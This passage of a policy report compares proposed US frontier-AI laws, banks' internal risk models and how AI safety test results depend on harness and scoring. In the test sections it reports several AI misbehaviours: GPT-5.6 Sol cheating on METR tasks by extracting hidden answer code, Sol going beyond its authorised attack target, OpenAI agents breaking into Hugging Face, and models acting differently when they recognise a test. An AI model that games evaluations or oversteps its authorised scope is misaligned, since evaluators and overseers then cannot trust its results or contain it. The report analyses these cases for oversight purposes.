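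If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the department must apply them to the model before making a final finding. Published methods would give developers and verifiers a common test to prepare for, though the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any.

A risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent. Suppose Eastlake estimates a 20 percent yearly chance of a $100 billion attack but sees no sign that anyone is preparing one. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a court might not accept that a 20 percent chance over a year qualifies. The developer could then keep selling a model that its own verifier had judged unacceptable.

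### Government tests before release

The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), would have the government examine models itself. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before releasing them, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

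The NSA would have 30 days and could extend that by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after implementing the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This is an approval regime with approval by default. The deadline limits the delay that worries critics of approval regimes, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through if it ran out of time.

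President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 takes a voluntary approach. It directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

| | Who examines the model | When | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
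| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | At least every six months | An emergency order, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release | Failure to implement the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| June 2026 executive order | The government, if the developer agrees | Before release to other partners | Nothing in the order |

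Gottheimer argues that voluntary tests can't replace national security oversight, and that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. He also told reporters that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". His point about clearances is a serious objection to relying on private verifiers for cyber and weapons tests, since judging an attack realistically may require secret information. If one agency tested every model with the same tasks and number of attempts, its results would also be far easier to compare than those of competing verifiers.

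Opponents of mandatory review can object to the two-month delay. A competitor may release a better model in that time, and a developer would face the delay again after each substantial modification. A secret agency's findings would also be hard for outsiders to check or for developers to challenge. Supporters of the executive order can add that voluntary cooperation started at once, needed no new law and gives developers less reason to withhold information. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

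The NSA's review would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a review before release would not stop a model from escaping before its developer submits it. The FRONTIER Act does somewhat better because its emergency orders cover development and internal use. Developers would also have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if it did little damage.

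Other proposals focus on the power to stop a model. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a court, which could act only on an imminent risk. A judge is more independent of the administration than a cabinet secretary, but would have to rule quickly on evidence that few people understand. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order was final.

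Congress could pass more than one of these bills, but it would have to reconcile their provisions. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the American AI Security Act referred expressly to that provision, a developer could argue that the NSA had no power to hold back the models it considered most dangerous.

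### The dispute over state laws

H.R. 9925 would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and keep their general laws and child-protection rules.

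The ban would cover all AI developers, while the federal duties would apply only to those above the thresholds. It would also prevent a state from going further than the federal rules. For example, if the federal regulations contained only content requirements, New York could not define what it means to describe a test "in detail".

The sponsors argue that one national standard is clearer for companies and better than fifty different ones. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made this argument in the bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules would hurt smaller businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replies that Congress should match the strongest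 state protections.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the June draft's three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The ban in H.R. 9925 as introduced has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Courts might struggle to decide which law is more protective. If a state required ten attempts per task and the federal rule required as much effort as a well-funded criminal group would make, the state's rule would be stricter for some models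 and less strict for others.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

As of early December, the original bill does not appear to have had a hearing, a committee vote or a floor vote. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September and to add language on containing models during tests. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats,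 who won majorities in both chambers in November, will then decide which version to introduce.

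## Banks' internal risk models: what happened when regulators compared them

Disagreement between two verifiers about the same AI model is still a hypothetical problem, but bank regulators face a real version of it. They let large banks calculate their required capital with their own risk models. In 2013, regulators published three comparisons in which groups of 15 to 32 banks applied their models to the same borrowers or trades. For one collection of trades, the strictest result was about three times the most lenient.

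A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders lose before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres, writes minimum capital standards, which each country then puts into its own law. Banks generally regard capital as more expensive than borrowed money, so they have a reason to prefer a model that produces a lower capital requirement.

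### How a loan becomes a capital requirement

Banks must hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and most must also hold extra buffers. Loans of €100 million with a risk weight of 100 percent require €8 million of capital, and with a weight of 50 percent they require €4 million. Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank puts its own estimates into a formula that the Committee wrote.

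The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* (2019) uses four inputs:

- the probability of default, or PD, which is the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year
- the loss given default, or LGD, which is the share of the money the bank would lose if that happened
- the exposure at default, which is the amount the borrower would owe at that point
- the maturity, which is the time left on the loan.

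In the "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates the PD and the regulator supplies most of the other inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates the LGD and the exposure.

For a loan to a large company, the formula converts the PD into the much higher default rate expected in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. A PD of 1 percent becomes about 14 percent. The formula then subtracts the original 1 percent, because banks must cover ordinary expected losses separately. With an LGD of 45 percent, defaults on the remaining 13 percent of loans would cost the bank about 5.9 percent of the amount lent. An adjustment for a maturity of two and a half years raises this to 7.39 percent, or €7.39 million on loans of €100 million. Multiplying 7.39 percent by 12.5, the inverse of 8 percent, gives a risk weight of about 92 percent.

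### What a supervisor requires before approving a model

A bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own ratings, according to the Basel Committee. Under the rules in force at the time of the comparisons, it had to sort companies that were not in default into at least seven grades and base each estimated probability of default (PD) on at least five years of data. It also had to use the same ratings in its own lending decisions, so that it couldn't keep a separate, more favorable set for the regulator. At least once a year, it had to compare its predictions with actual defaults.

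An inspector can quickly check whether a bank meets the minimum requirements for the number of grades and years of data. Other requirements are much looser. For example, a bank's estimate of loss given default (LGD) must reflect an economic downturn, but the Committee deliberately left the definition of a downturn flexible.

An approved risk model binds a bank more tightly than a published safety framework binds an AI developer in California. In the EU, for instance, a bank needs new permission before it makes a material change to its model. If the bank no longer meets the conditions for approval, the supervisor can withdraw permission and require it to return to the standardised risk weights.

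### One portfolio and two approved models

Two hypothetical banks hold identical portfolios of 20 loans, each of €5 million, to similar large companies. Both use a loss given default (LGD) of 45 percent and a maturity of two and a half years. They also have the same records, covering 1,000 comparable companies a year, but Bank A uses only the latest five years, all good, while Bank B uses ten years that include a recession. The risk weights come from the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

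| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the data | 25 in 5,000 company-years | 100 in 10,000 company-years |
| PD | 0.5% | 1% |
| Default rate in the very bad year | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Risk weight | 69.61% | 92.32% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €69.6 million | €92.3 million |
| Capital at 8% | €5.57 million | €7.39 million |

With the same capital, Bank A could make about a third more of these loans than Bank B. If Bank A also estimated an LGD of 30 percent instead of 45, its capital requirement would fall to €3.71 million, half of Bank B's, because the requirement is proportional to the LGD.

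Real banks have made choices similar to Bank A's, although its supervisor might object that five good years are not a full economic cycle. In its comparison of credit models, published in July 2013, the Committee found two banks whose data did not cover the most recent global financial crisis. Their supervisors had already told them to redevelop the models.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

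The Basel Committee made that comparison in its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). It sent 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave its estimated probability of default (PD) for every borrower on the list to which it had exposure and, if it used the advanced approach, its estimated loss given default (LGD). These were the estimates the banks used to calculate their actual capital. Supervisors then visited 12 of the banks to find out why their estimates differed.

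The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky the borrowers were, and especially about how much a bank would lose if a borrower defaulted (loss given default, or LGD). For many governments, the middle half of the banks' LGD estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. When the Committee replaced every bank's LGD with the median for that borrower, the spread of risk weights fell by about 70 percent for governments and by 30 to 35 percent for companies.

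To estimate the effect on whole banks, the Committee assumed that each one reported a capital ratio of 10 percent and recalculated the ratio with the median risk weights. One bank's ratio dropped to 7.8 percent and another's rose to 11.8 percent, but 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10 percent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the borrowers on the list were typical of each bank's lending to governments, banks and companies, and the list covered less than a tenth of the average bank's corporate lending.

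Because all the banks rated the same borrowers, the exercise could not show how much of the variation in their actual risk weights was justified by differences in their assets. To estimate this, the Committee analysed supervisory data on about 100 banks. It attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to real differences in what the banks held, such as more mortgages or fewer corporate loans. The rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors, which the Committee could only partly separate. Older capital floors and the use of standardised weights for part of a bank's lending, both of which depend on national rules, accounted for about 3 and 5 percent of the overall variation, respectively.

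The median was only a reference point, since nobody knew the true risk. The Basel Committee pointed out that an outlier may be right, and that two banks may agree because both have made faulty estimates.

### The trading-book comparisons

Banks' models for shares, bonds and other traded assets relied heavily at the time on value at risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The rules require banks to multiply this figure by at least three, and supervisors can impose a higher multiplier on a bank whose model they trust less.

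The first comparison, the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (January 2013), covered 15 banks and mostly simple trades. Supervisors' multipliers alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation between banks' results for a diversified portfolio. Other supervisory decisions added to the variation, such as not letting banks assume that gains on one type of asset would offset losses on another. A few modelling choices explained most of the rest.

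The second was the Basel Committee's December report, in which 17 banks from nine jurisdictions valued 35 portfolios that included more complex products. For the portfolio that combined them all, the implied capital ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Setting every multiplier to three left that range unchanged. Supervisors had chosen more similar multipliers than the year before, so the Committee attributed the vast majority of the variation to modelling.

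| | January 2013, trading | July 2013, credit | December 2013, trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 31% of the mean for a diversified portfolio | A ratio of 10% could become 7.8% or 11.8% | €6.3 million to €19.7 million for the largest portfolio |
| Differences in actual risk | Removed by the design | Removed by the design; up to three-quarters in the separate analysis of banks' real assets | Removed by the design |
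| Supervisors' decisions | About a quarter from multipliers, plus other restrictions | Only partly measured | Little effect |
| Modelling choices | Most of the remainder | Mainly LGD, then PD | The vast majority |

One modelling choice is how much diversification reduces risk. A loss on oil may coincide with a gain on bonds, so a bank can hold less capital for a mixed portfolio than for its parts held separately. For the largest portfolio in December, the banks' estimates of this reduction ranged from 60 to 87 percent. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, the bank with the lowest estimate would count €40 million and the bank with the highest would count €13 million.

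The Committee also recalculated each bank's value at risk using the same length of data, scaling and percentile. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the banks' calculations of what the same portfolios would have gained or lost on past days. If a regulator standardised only the most visible settings of an AI test, such as the number of attempts, much of the disagreement might likewise remain.

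### Did banks choose lower estimates on purpose?

The comparisons show that banks' estimates differ, but honest disagreement could explain all of the differences. To test whether banks understate risk to reduce the capital they must hold, researchers have compared the banks' predictions with actual outcomes.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual German loans. Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007, and banks moved their portfolios to it in stages, so for several years the researchers could observe loans under the old and new rules. In the 2014 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than actual default rates. Half a point is the difference between Bank A and Bank B, and if the true probability of default on Bank A's loans is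 1 percent, Bank A has about a quarter less capital than the formula would require.

The banks' low risk estimates are hard to explain as bad luck, even though the financial crisis began soon after the reform and a bank could say that nobody had predicted so many defaults. The crisis also hit loans under the old rules, yet Behn and colleagues found higher default and loss rates on loans made under the model-based approach. Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the extra risk. The 2022 version of the paper adds that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so.

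In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found a similar pattern in trading. They counted the days on which large banks lost more than their reported value at risk. A correct model should produce about 0.6 such days in a quarter of 63 trading days. Banks had substantially more of them in the quarter after their equity capital fell, as one would expect if banks that were short of capital under-reported their risk. Turbulent markets could explain both the fall in equity and the extra days of excess losses, so the researchers also used a step in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting changes. Those results again pointed to an incentive to save capital.

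The penalty for a bad model was modest. A bank with five or more breaches in 250 trading days faced a higher multiplier, which normally rose from three to a maximum of four. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €10 million. It must hold €30 million of capital if it reports that figure. If it reports €7 million instead, it must hold €21 million at first and only €28 million once the multiplier reaches four. Underreporting saves the bank capital even after it is caught, unless the supervisor withdraws its approval of the model or takes other action.

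### Limits on inputs and outputs

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on reforms that kept internal credit models but gave banks less room to use them.

Some of the new limits apply to the formula's inputs. The Basel Committee now requires a PD of at least 0.05 percent for every borrower except governments, up from 0.03 percent. For a large company with the same LGD and maturity as before, this raises the capital on €100 million of loans from about €1.16 million to €1.57 million. It doesn't narrow the gap between Bank A and Bank B, because both banks' estimates are far above the minimum. The Committee also barred the advanced approach for loans to banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, because these borrowers have too few defaults to support a bank's own LGD estimate. This does more to reduce the disagreement found in July 2013, because LGD caused more of it than PD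 did.

The other main limit is the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what they would be under the standardised approach, whatever its own models calculate. The following example assumes that a bank holds nothing but €100 million of loans to companies without a credit rating, for which the standardised risk weight is 100 percent.

| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight from the model | Risk weight after the floor | Capital |
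|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | 72.5% | €5.80 million |
| 0.5% (Bank A) | 69.61% | 72.5% | €5.80 million |
| 1% (Bank B) | 92.32% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |

The floor raises Bank A's requirement from €5.57 million to €5.80 million and sets the same requirement for a bank whose borrowers are ten times less likely to default. That bank could replace its safe loans with Bank A's riskier ones without needing more capital. This is the main objection to floors, because regulators let banks use models so that capital would depend on risk.

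Defenders of the floor can reply that it applies to a bank's total, so it may not affect a bank with a mixed portfolio. It also overrides models where the least evidence supports them. A bank with 20 borrowers, each with an annual probability of default of 0.05 percent, expects one default in a hundred years, so its own experience can hardly confirm the figure.

A floor works only if banks can't influence it. In the December 2013 comparison, one type of complex trade already had a floor, but banks calculated it from their own PDs and LGDs, and it varied more from bank to bank than any of the models. EU law has partly recreated this problem. Until the end of 2032, EU banks calculating the output floor can use a risk weight of 65 percent instead of 100 for unrated companies whose PD they estimate at no more than 0.5 percent. Bank A's estimate just qualifies, so its floor would fall to about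 47 percent (72.5 percent of 65), which is too low to affect the bank. Bank B could not use the lower weight for the same companies.

### Repeating the comparison every year

The European Banking Authority (EBA) ran a trading-book exercise in 2013 alongside the Basel Committee's, using the same number of general portfolios. Comparisons have since become routine in the EU. A 2013 directive requires banks with approved models to report their results for common benchmark portfolios, and requires supervisors to assess the models at least once a year. The EBA designs the portfolios and publishes reports on the results for credit and trading.

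If a bank's results differ greatly from those of its peers, the supervisor has to investigate. If the model clearly understates required capital and differences in risk don't explain it, the supervisor has to take corrective action. The directive forbids corrections that push all banks towards one preferred method or encourage them to copy one another. The Basel Committee also wants to keep some variety in models, since banks that all measure risk the same way might try to sell the same assets at once.

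Benchmarking can also make cautious banks less cautious. A bank that learns its risk estimates are well above the median may lower them. If enough banks do this, their results will become more comparable, but the banking system will become less safe. The Basel Committee warned in 2013 that benchmarks should not be treated as safe estimates that a bank could adopt without question, and that reducing variation should not lower risk weights in general.

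Some evidence suggests that comparisons help. Between the two trading exercises of 2013, results became more similar for a fairly new type of model that measures the risk of defaults and downgrades. The Basel Committee thought this might reflect maturing practice, but noted that the first exercise had included some models that supervisors had not yet approved. During the visits for the credit comparison, some banks said they had since changed their models, partly because their supervisors had followed up.

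### Slow adoption of the output floor

The original timetable, as Management Solutions (2018), a consultancy, summarised it, started the reforms in January 2022 and brought the floor to 72.5 percent in 2027. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Basel Committee postponed the start to January 2023. Many countries took longer:

- The EU began applying a floor in January 2025 and is raising it in steps to 72.5 percent in 2030.
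- The United Kingdom chose January 2027 as its starting date.
- Canada started early and reached 67.5 percent, but in February 2025 its regulator put further increases on hold.
- US regulators proposed in July 2023 to stop large banks from using their own credit models to calculate capital. Banks objected strongly, and the regulators had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025.

Regulators compared the banks' models in 2013 and agreed on a floor four years later, and the EU will take another 13 years to apply it in full. Frontier AI developers replace their models every year or two, so a correction this slow would arrive many model generations late.

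### Losses that regulators can count

Bank regulators can check banks' risk estimates against the defaults that occur every year, an advantage AI regulators lack. Among 1,000 companies, a probability of default (PD) of 0.5 percent implies 5 defaults a year and a PD of 1 percent implies 10, so a few years of results will usually show which estimate is closer. The Basel Committee has banks publish a table comparing their PDs with actual defaults, so outsiders can make the same comparison. Behn and colleagues could detect understated risk only because the defaults eventually happened.

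Even with this record, the checks are imperfect. If a bank's losses exceed its trading model's estimate twice as often as they should, there is still about a 44 percent chance that the model will show fewer than five breaches in 250 days and the bank will avoid a higher multiplier. The evidence is thinner for large loans. For the 20 loans in the example, the chance of seeing no default in ten years is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent, if the true PD is 1 percent, and about 37 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Ten years without a default would therefore do little to settle the disagreement between Bank A and Bank B.

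Banks' risk estimates differed most for governments, which rarely default. No catastrophe caused by AI has been recorded, so developers have even less evidence to bring their estimates closer together. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, may eventually provide enough cases to check predictions about ordinary cyberattacks, but they would be much less useful for estimating the chance of an attack that costs $100 billion.

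Banks also report in the same units. Every bank's model has to produce a probability of default, a loss given default and finally an amount of money, and the regulator can calculate a standardised figure for the same loan. An output floor for AI would need a similar outside measure, perhaps a set of common reference tasks, and regulators would have to agree on how much danger a given score represents.

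## How far developers' safety tests can be compared today

Banks' risk models all produce an amount of money, whereas AI developers' tests produce scores that depend on how many attempts the model gets, as in the invented cyber plan. If a model has a 40 percent chance of solving any task on a single independent attempt, and one success is enough, its expected score is 40 percent with one attempt per task and 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or 92 percent, with five. The number of attempts therefore determines whether the expected score exceeds a 50 percent threshold.

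Chance can't explain a gap this large. With 100 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points for a score of 40 percent (1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100)) and about 5 points for a score of 92 percent. With one attempt per task, a model whose true success rate is 40 percent would score 50 percent or higher by luck only about 3 percent of the time.

A reader also can't convert one kind of score into the other. The calculation works only because every task in the example is equally hard. If the model always solved 40 of the tasks and never solved the other 60, it would score 40 percent with any number of attempts. To compare the two methods on a real test, the reader would need the results for each task.

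### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A different scoring decision changed the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

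METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
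|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer points out that Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule, which does not count cheating as success. If cheating did count, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

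All three rules can mislead. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although breaking into a test environment is some evidence of hacking skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

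METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. If a law had required extra safeguards above 50 hours, the regulator would have had to decide how to score cheating before it could tell whether Sol needed them.

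Such estimates were imprecise even before cheating became a serious problem. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the model's efficiency with that of human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best result for OpenAI's model was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

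The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It lets the model write notes and carry them forward, but discards the rest of the model's private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
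| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent run about $26,000.

Readers easily miss such differences. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

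OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. Its staff were puzzled by Sol's low score and found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game from its memory (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use the settings it uses in its own products.

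ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, but the same harness can underrate one model more than another. If two models were equally dangerous in an attacker's hands but only one depended on keeping its reasoning, a common harness that deletes reasoning would make that one look safer. Each model's best harness is more relevant for judging danger because an attacker would use it, and the EU's elicitation rule also supports this approach, but the score then depends on how much work went into each harness.

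OpenAI's staff investigated because the score was embarrassingly low. On a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a low score spares the developer expensive safeguards, so the developer has much less reason to look for a faulty setting.

Companies that sell harnesses have the opposite bias. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The claim needs independent confirmation, but it suggests that Astra is not the only model that scores below its ability with a plain harness.

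### The same choices in tests of dangerous abilities

Time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 scores measure general capability, but similar choices also affect tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, contains several examples.

One biology test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's threshold is 80 percent, based on experts' most common answers. Astra got 38 questions right (63.33 percent), but it refused many of the others or answered them only partly. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals and partial answers as successes, because a person who got past the model's safeguards might obtain the answers. On that measure, Astra scored 90 percent (54 questions).

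SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its calculations. If OpenAI had done the same, and the 16 extra questions were all refusals, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. The model is therefore above the threshold under two of the three rules and below it under the third. A developer that published only the raw score could lower it by training the model to refuse more often.

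Testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained not to refuse, largely avoids the problem. OpenAI used one for several of the tests linked to its highest level of biological risk.

The choice of scoring rule doesn't always change a test's conclusion. On a set of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI reported 55.8 percent without adjustment and 63.1 percent with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio reported 57.8 percent for a pre-release version of Astra. Applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60 percent, which is within sampling error of SecureBio's result. All four scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31 percent.

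The difference between average and best performance in the opening calculation also appears in real cybersecurity results. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI used as an outside tester, has a benchmark of ten long hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of them at least once, but its average success rate was 27 percent. Sol would therefore be above a 50 percent threshold if the measure were tasks solved at least once, but below it if the measure were average success rate. Astra solved nine at least once and averaged 59 percent, so it would be above the threshold on both measures.

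Irregular and OpenAI also reached different findings on Astra's ability to attack hardened systems, which matters for its classification. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is at the "Critical" cyber level if, for instance, it can develop working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. Irregular observed no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra broke into the official release of a browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

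Elicitation may partly explain the difference. OpenAI let the main model direct up to 64 others, gave it web access and ran the browser attack for 41 hours in total. Irregular worked in isolated environments without public internet access. The targets also differed, and the two teams may define "hardened" differently. A regulator that had only Irregular's report might reasonably have placed Astra below the Critical level.

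Results are hardest to compare for tests of misalignment, which check whether a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none when tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Another company's failure rate would be of little use for comparison unless its test used the same situations.

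A measured rate of zero also has a margin of error. If a model went too far in 3 percent of cases, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no such case in 100 runs. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

### Different thresholds for the same danger

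Even identical scores could lead to different decisions, because developers define their thresholds differently. The table below draws on the Astra card, the card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known severe threats. Critical: help for experts with a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole engineering cycle without people | CB-1: abilities relating to the synthesis of known weapons. CB-2: the same for novel weapons | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes |
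| Cyberattacks | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Cards compare a model's results with those of earlier Anthropic models | Risk analysis looks at how far the model reduces the cost of high-impact attacks |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical levels for "AI self-improvement" | Substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers, or dramatically speeding up progress | Separate levels for machine-learning research |

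OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological levels both distinguish known from new weapons, but OpenAI's also depend on who the model helps. Astra reached OpenAI's High level but not Critical, and Claude Opus 5 reached Anthropic's CB-1 but not CB-2. These results are not necessarily equivalent, because a model that greatly helped experts with a known weapon but was useless to novices could reach CB-1 without clearly reaching either of OpenAI's levels.

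Anthropic's Mythos 5 was close to such a boundary. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but said this was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI emphasises what a model can do alone, whereas Google DeepMind asks experts to estimate the cost of each step in a major attack and how much AI could reduce it. Suppose a model cuts the cost of an attack from €1 million to €200,000 but needs a skilled person to direct every step. That model might worry Google DeepMind without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. A model that could attack hardened systems alone, but for more than human experts would charge, might reach the Critical level without worrying Google DeepMind.

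Google DeepMind also has an earlier warning stage, the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it for cyber risk without reaching the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published policies. A headline saying a model had "reached a cyber threshold" could therefore mean something much less serious for one company than for another.

Turning these descriptions into numbers takes more judgement. For three of its four tests for the High biological level, OpenAI sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts' scores. One of these expert groups had only 12 scientists, so two or three people largely determined the threshold. Such a threshold has sampling error, in addition to the error in the model's score.

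OpenAI had no natural human baseline for the Critical biological level, so it set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It acknowledges that setting them was difficult. In one of these tests, the model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, and Astra's best score was 0.40. Another company could survey 14 other experts and set the threshold at 0.35, which Astra's score would exceed.

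### What developers disclose about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute has compared what eight companies published about elicitation for their 2025 models.

| Company | Examples of what it reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five attempts in a virology test; helpful-only versions in weapons tests; tools |
| OpenAI | Twelve attempts in capture-the-flag and simulated network tests; tools |
| Google DeepMind | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 50 in tests of deception; tools |
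| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No mention of elicitation methods |

The three companies that reported how many attempts they allowed a model differed enough that the number could decide a test's result. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving each task on a single attempt would be expected to solve 40 percent of the tasks with 10 attempts at each, 46 percent with 12 and 92 percent with 50.

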